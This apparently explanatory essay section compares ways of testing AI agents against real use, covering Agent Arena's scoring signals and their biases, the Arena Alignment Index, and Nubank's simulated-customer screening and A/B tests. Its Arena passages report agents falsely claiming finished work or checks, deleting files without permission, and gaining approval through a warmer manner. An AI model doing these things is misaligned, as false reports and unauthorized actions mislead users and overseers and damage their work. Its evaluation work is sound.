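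Arena calls its method "causal tracing". Because chance decides which model gets which session, no model systematically receives easier tasks or more patient users. Differences in average results are therefore effects of the models, apart from sampling error. At launch Arena recorded five signals:

| Signal | What it records |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
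| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the model's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many attempts the model needed to get a working command after its own error |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

For each signal, a model's score is the difference between its own average result and the average for all models. If Ȳ_m is the average result in sessions with model m and there are M models, the score is roughly

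Ȳ_m − (1/M) Σ Ȳ_k,

where the sum runs over all the models. Arena weights the sessions so that a model doesn't count for more in the average just because the site assigned it more often, and gives recent sessions more weight. If three models have confirmed success rates of 70%, 60% and 50%, their scores are +10, 0 and −10 points. When a fourth model with a rate of 80% joins, the average rises to 65% and the best of the original three drops to +5 without having changed.

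The overall score is the plain average of the five signals. On August 13, 2026, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of +12.19%. It is hard to tell from this score how much users benefit, because the average counts a one-point improvement in avoiding calls to nonexistent tools the same as a one-point improvement in confirmed success, while a user who never notices a failed tool call would weigh them very differently.

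### What randomization can't correct

Random assignment makes the sessions comparable, but some signals counted only a subset of each model's sessions, and the model's behaviour determined that subset. Suppose that over 100 tasks, model A makes 10 mistakes and fixes 6 when the user points them out, while model B makes 40 and fixes 32. B scores higher on steerability, at 80% compared with 60%, although it leaves twice as many mistakes unfixed (8 compared with 4).

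Arena found this problem in its own results. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but this did not raise their scores on the signal. On September 30 Arena began scoring every answer it could judge, so getting something right the first time also counts. On October 12 it replaced bash recovery, which had the same flaw, with a measure of how many commands fail. The old rules had also misclassified some commands, for example by treating an empty search result as an error. Arena now uses an LLM judge to decide whether a command failed because of the model.

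Confirmed success has the same weakness as thumbs-up clicks, because a model with a warmer manner can get more approvals without satisfying more users. According to Arena (2026), the site may switch to another model during a session if an answer is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user, but it could hide some failures, depending on how Arena scores those sessions.

Users also can't disapprove of failures they don't see. Arena found that agents sometimes claimed to have finished a task when part of it was undone. A user who believes such a claim may click "approve", so the first three signals can reward a false report of success. The Arena Alignment Index, which followed on October 8, directly measures how often agents make these false claims, act without permission, or attribute something to the user that the evidence contradicts. Arena compared 27 models on 90,000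 real sessions and found that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

Agent rankings can differ widely from the ranking by votes. On November 22, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were first and second in the text ranking. In that day's *Coding Index* (2026) from Arena, which uses 1,064,228 agent sessions, Carbon was seventh and Argon was not in the top fifteen. The index covers only coding and the text ranking covers everything, so this difference doesn't prove that the text votes were mistaken. But someone choosing a coding agent shouldn't rely on the text ranking.

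The index also isn't enough for choosing a model, because it doesn't include cost or time, which Arena lists beside it. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, but half of its tasks cost more than $33 and took an hour or longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about a quarter as much and scored slightly higher for completing tasks.

The main obstacle to applying these results elsewhere is that Agent Arena's users chose to visit a testing site and give their tasks to an unnamed model. A hospital or law firm with confidential files would probably not do so. People evidently use the site for practical work, since the 160,480 tasks it handled in one week included code writing (17.5%), research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). Randomization makes the comparison fair for these users, but it does not show whether others would get the same results.

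### Simulated customers at a bank

Nubank, a digital bank that operates in Brazil, has checked simulated conversations against results from its own customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank screens customer-service agents with Snowglobe, a simulator from Guardrails AI. Two of the researchers work at Guardrails AI, which has a commercial interest in the result.

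In Snowglobe, a language model plays a customer with a particular problem and manner, and replies to the agent's messages. The simulator also intercepts the agent's requests to the bank's systems, such as looking up a card delivery, and returns suitable made-up results, so the agent can complete a whole case without using a real account.

The researchers began with four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had already released. For each version, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. GPT-4.1-mini then checked both sets for five kinds of failure. The researchers also tried a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer without Snowglobe's detailed planning. The table gives the average failure rates.

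| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 36% | 34% | 38% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 46% |

Snowglobe put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order and identified both the best and the worst. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last. The choice of simulator evidently matters, but four versions are too few to show that Snowglobe is reliable. A random ordering would get at least five of the six pairs right about 17% of the time, and Snowglobe's correlation of 0.74 with the real rates could easily arise by chance with four points.

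The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19, and sent six messages instead of three. Seven people who knew the subject well read 100 conversations, half of them simulated, and correctly identified 77 as real or simulated. Because simulated customers volunteer more information, an agent that needs a lot of it could do well with them and badly with real customers. In the British medical experiment, testing with simulated patients also failed to reveal this difficulty.

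### From the simulator to live customers

Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor that handles more kinds of card request, aiming to reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. In simulation, the first version made such transfers in 22.4% of conversations. The next three versions did worse, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%, and the fifth reached 16.0%. If the simulator was accurate, testing there first kept three worse versions from reaching customers.

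In a live A/B test, the new agent beat the old card-delivery agent on both of Nubank's measures. The self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human, rose by 4.90 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 5.71). Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57).

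Alcobaça and colleagues attribute the gain in satisfaction to simulation-guided development. But the A/B test compared two different agents, and the new one had a wider range of functions. A live test of the fifth version against the first would have shown how much the simulated screening contributed.

A later test at Nubank gives clearer evidence. Nubank screened 29 configurations of freely available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one, Qwen3.5-122B, to replace GPT-5.2 in the same agent. In simulation, Qwen left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2. But it failed to retrieve a card's status 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, so the team revised Qwen's instructions before the live test. With real customers, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 points (interval 7.95 to 9.69), while satisfaction did not change significantly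 (−1.21 points, interval −3.97 to 1.55).

The predicted improvement in completing cases therefore appeared in live use. Satisfaction surveys alone would have missed it, as they missed the better treatment plans in the Nairobi clinics. The self-service rate measures outcomes more directly than a rating does, but it could also count customers who gave up without asking for help. The steady satisfaction score makes a large increase in such customers less likely, though the score covers only customers who answered the survey.

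None of the rejected configurations went live, so Nubank can't tell how many of them would have been more popular with customers. The simulator also doesn't test the bank's own systems, including their delays and errors.

### How far each method tests transfer

The three methods use different mixtures of real and simulated material.

| | Deployment simulation | Agent Arena | Nubank's screening |
|---|---|---|---|
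| Prompts | From users of the previous model | From visitors to the site | Written by a language model |
| Reaction to the new model's work | None | From the visitor | Written by a language model |
| Main measure | Graded misbehaviour | Approval, corrections and tool errors | Graded failures in service |
| Comparison with the developer's own users | Rates after release | None | Rates for four versions, and two A/B tests |

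Of the three methods, deployment simulation deals best with distribution shift in the prompts, at least for the part of ChatGPT's traffic that it samples. Only Agent Arena has real people react to the model's work before release, but its visitors may differ from a developer's users. Nubank's screening can assess a whole conversation instead of one answer, provided the simulated customer behaves enough like a real one.

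None of these tests follows people after the session ends. An agent's code may fail a month later, or a customer may discover that the card went to the wrong address. Nubank could check for repeat contacts about the same card, and Arena could ask visitors a few weeks later whether they still use what the agent built. Both could keep the random assignment, so the comparison between models would still be fair.

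Developers could also use OpenAI's practice of recording a forecast and then checking it to test preference evaluations. Before an A/B test, a developer would record which of two versions raters preferred and how large a difference in completed tasks that preference implied. The test would then measure the actual difference. Repeating this over many releases would show how often raters' choices predict better results, as long as the developer sometimes gave a small group of users the version that raters liked less.
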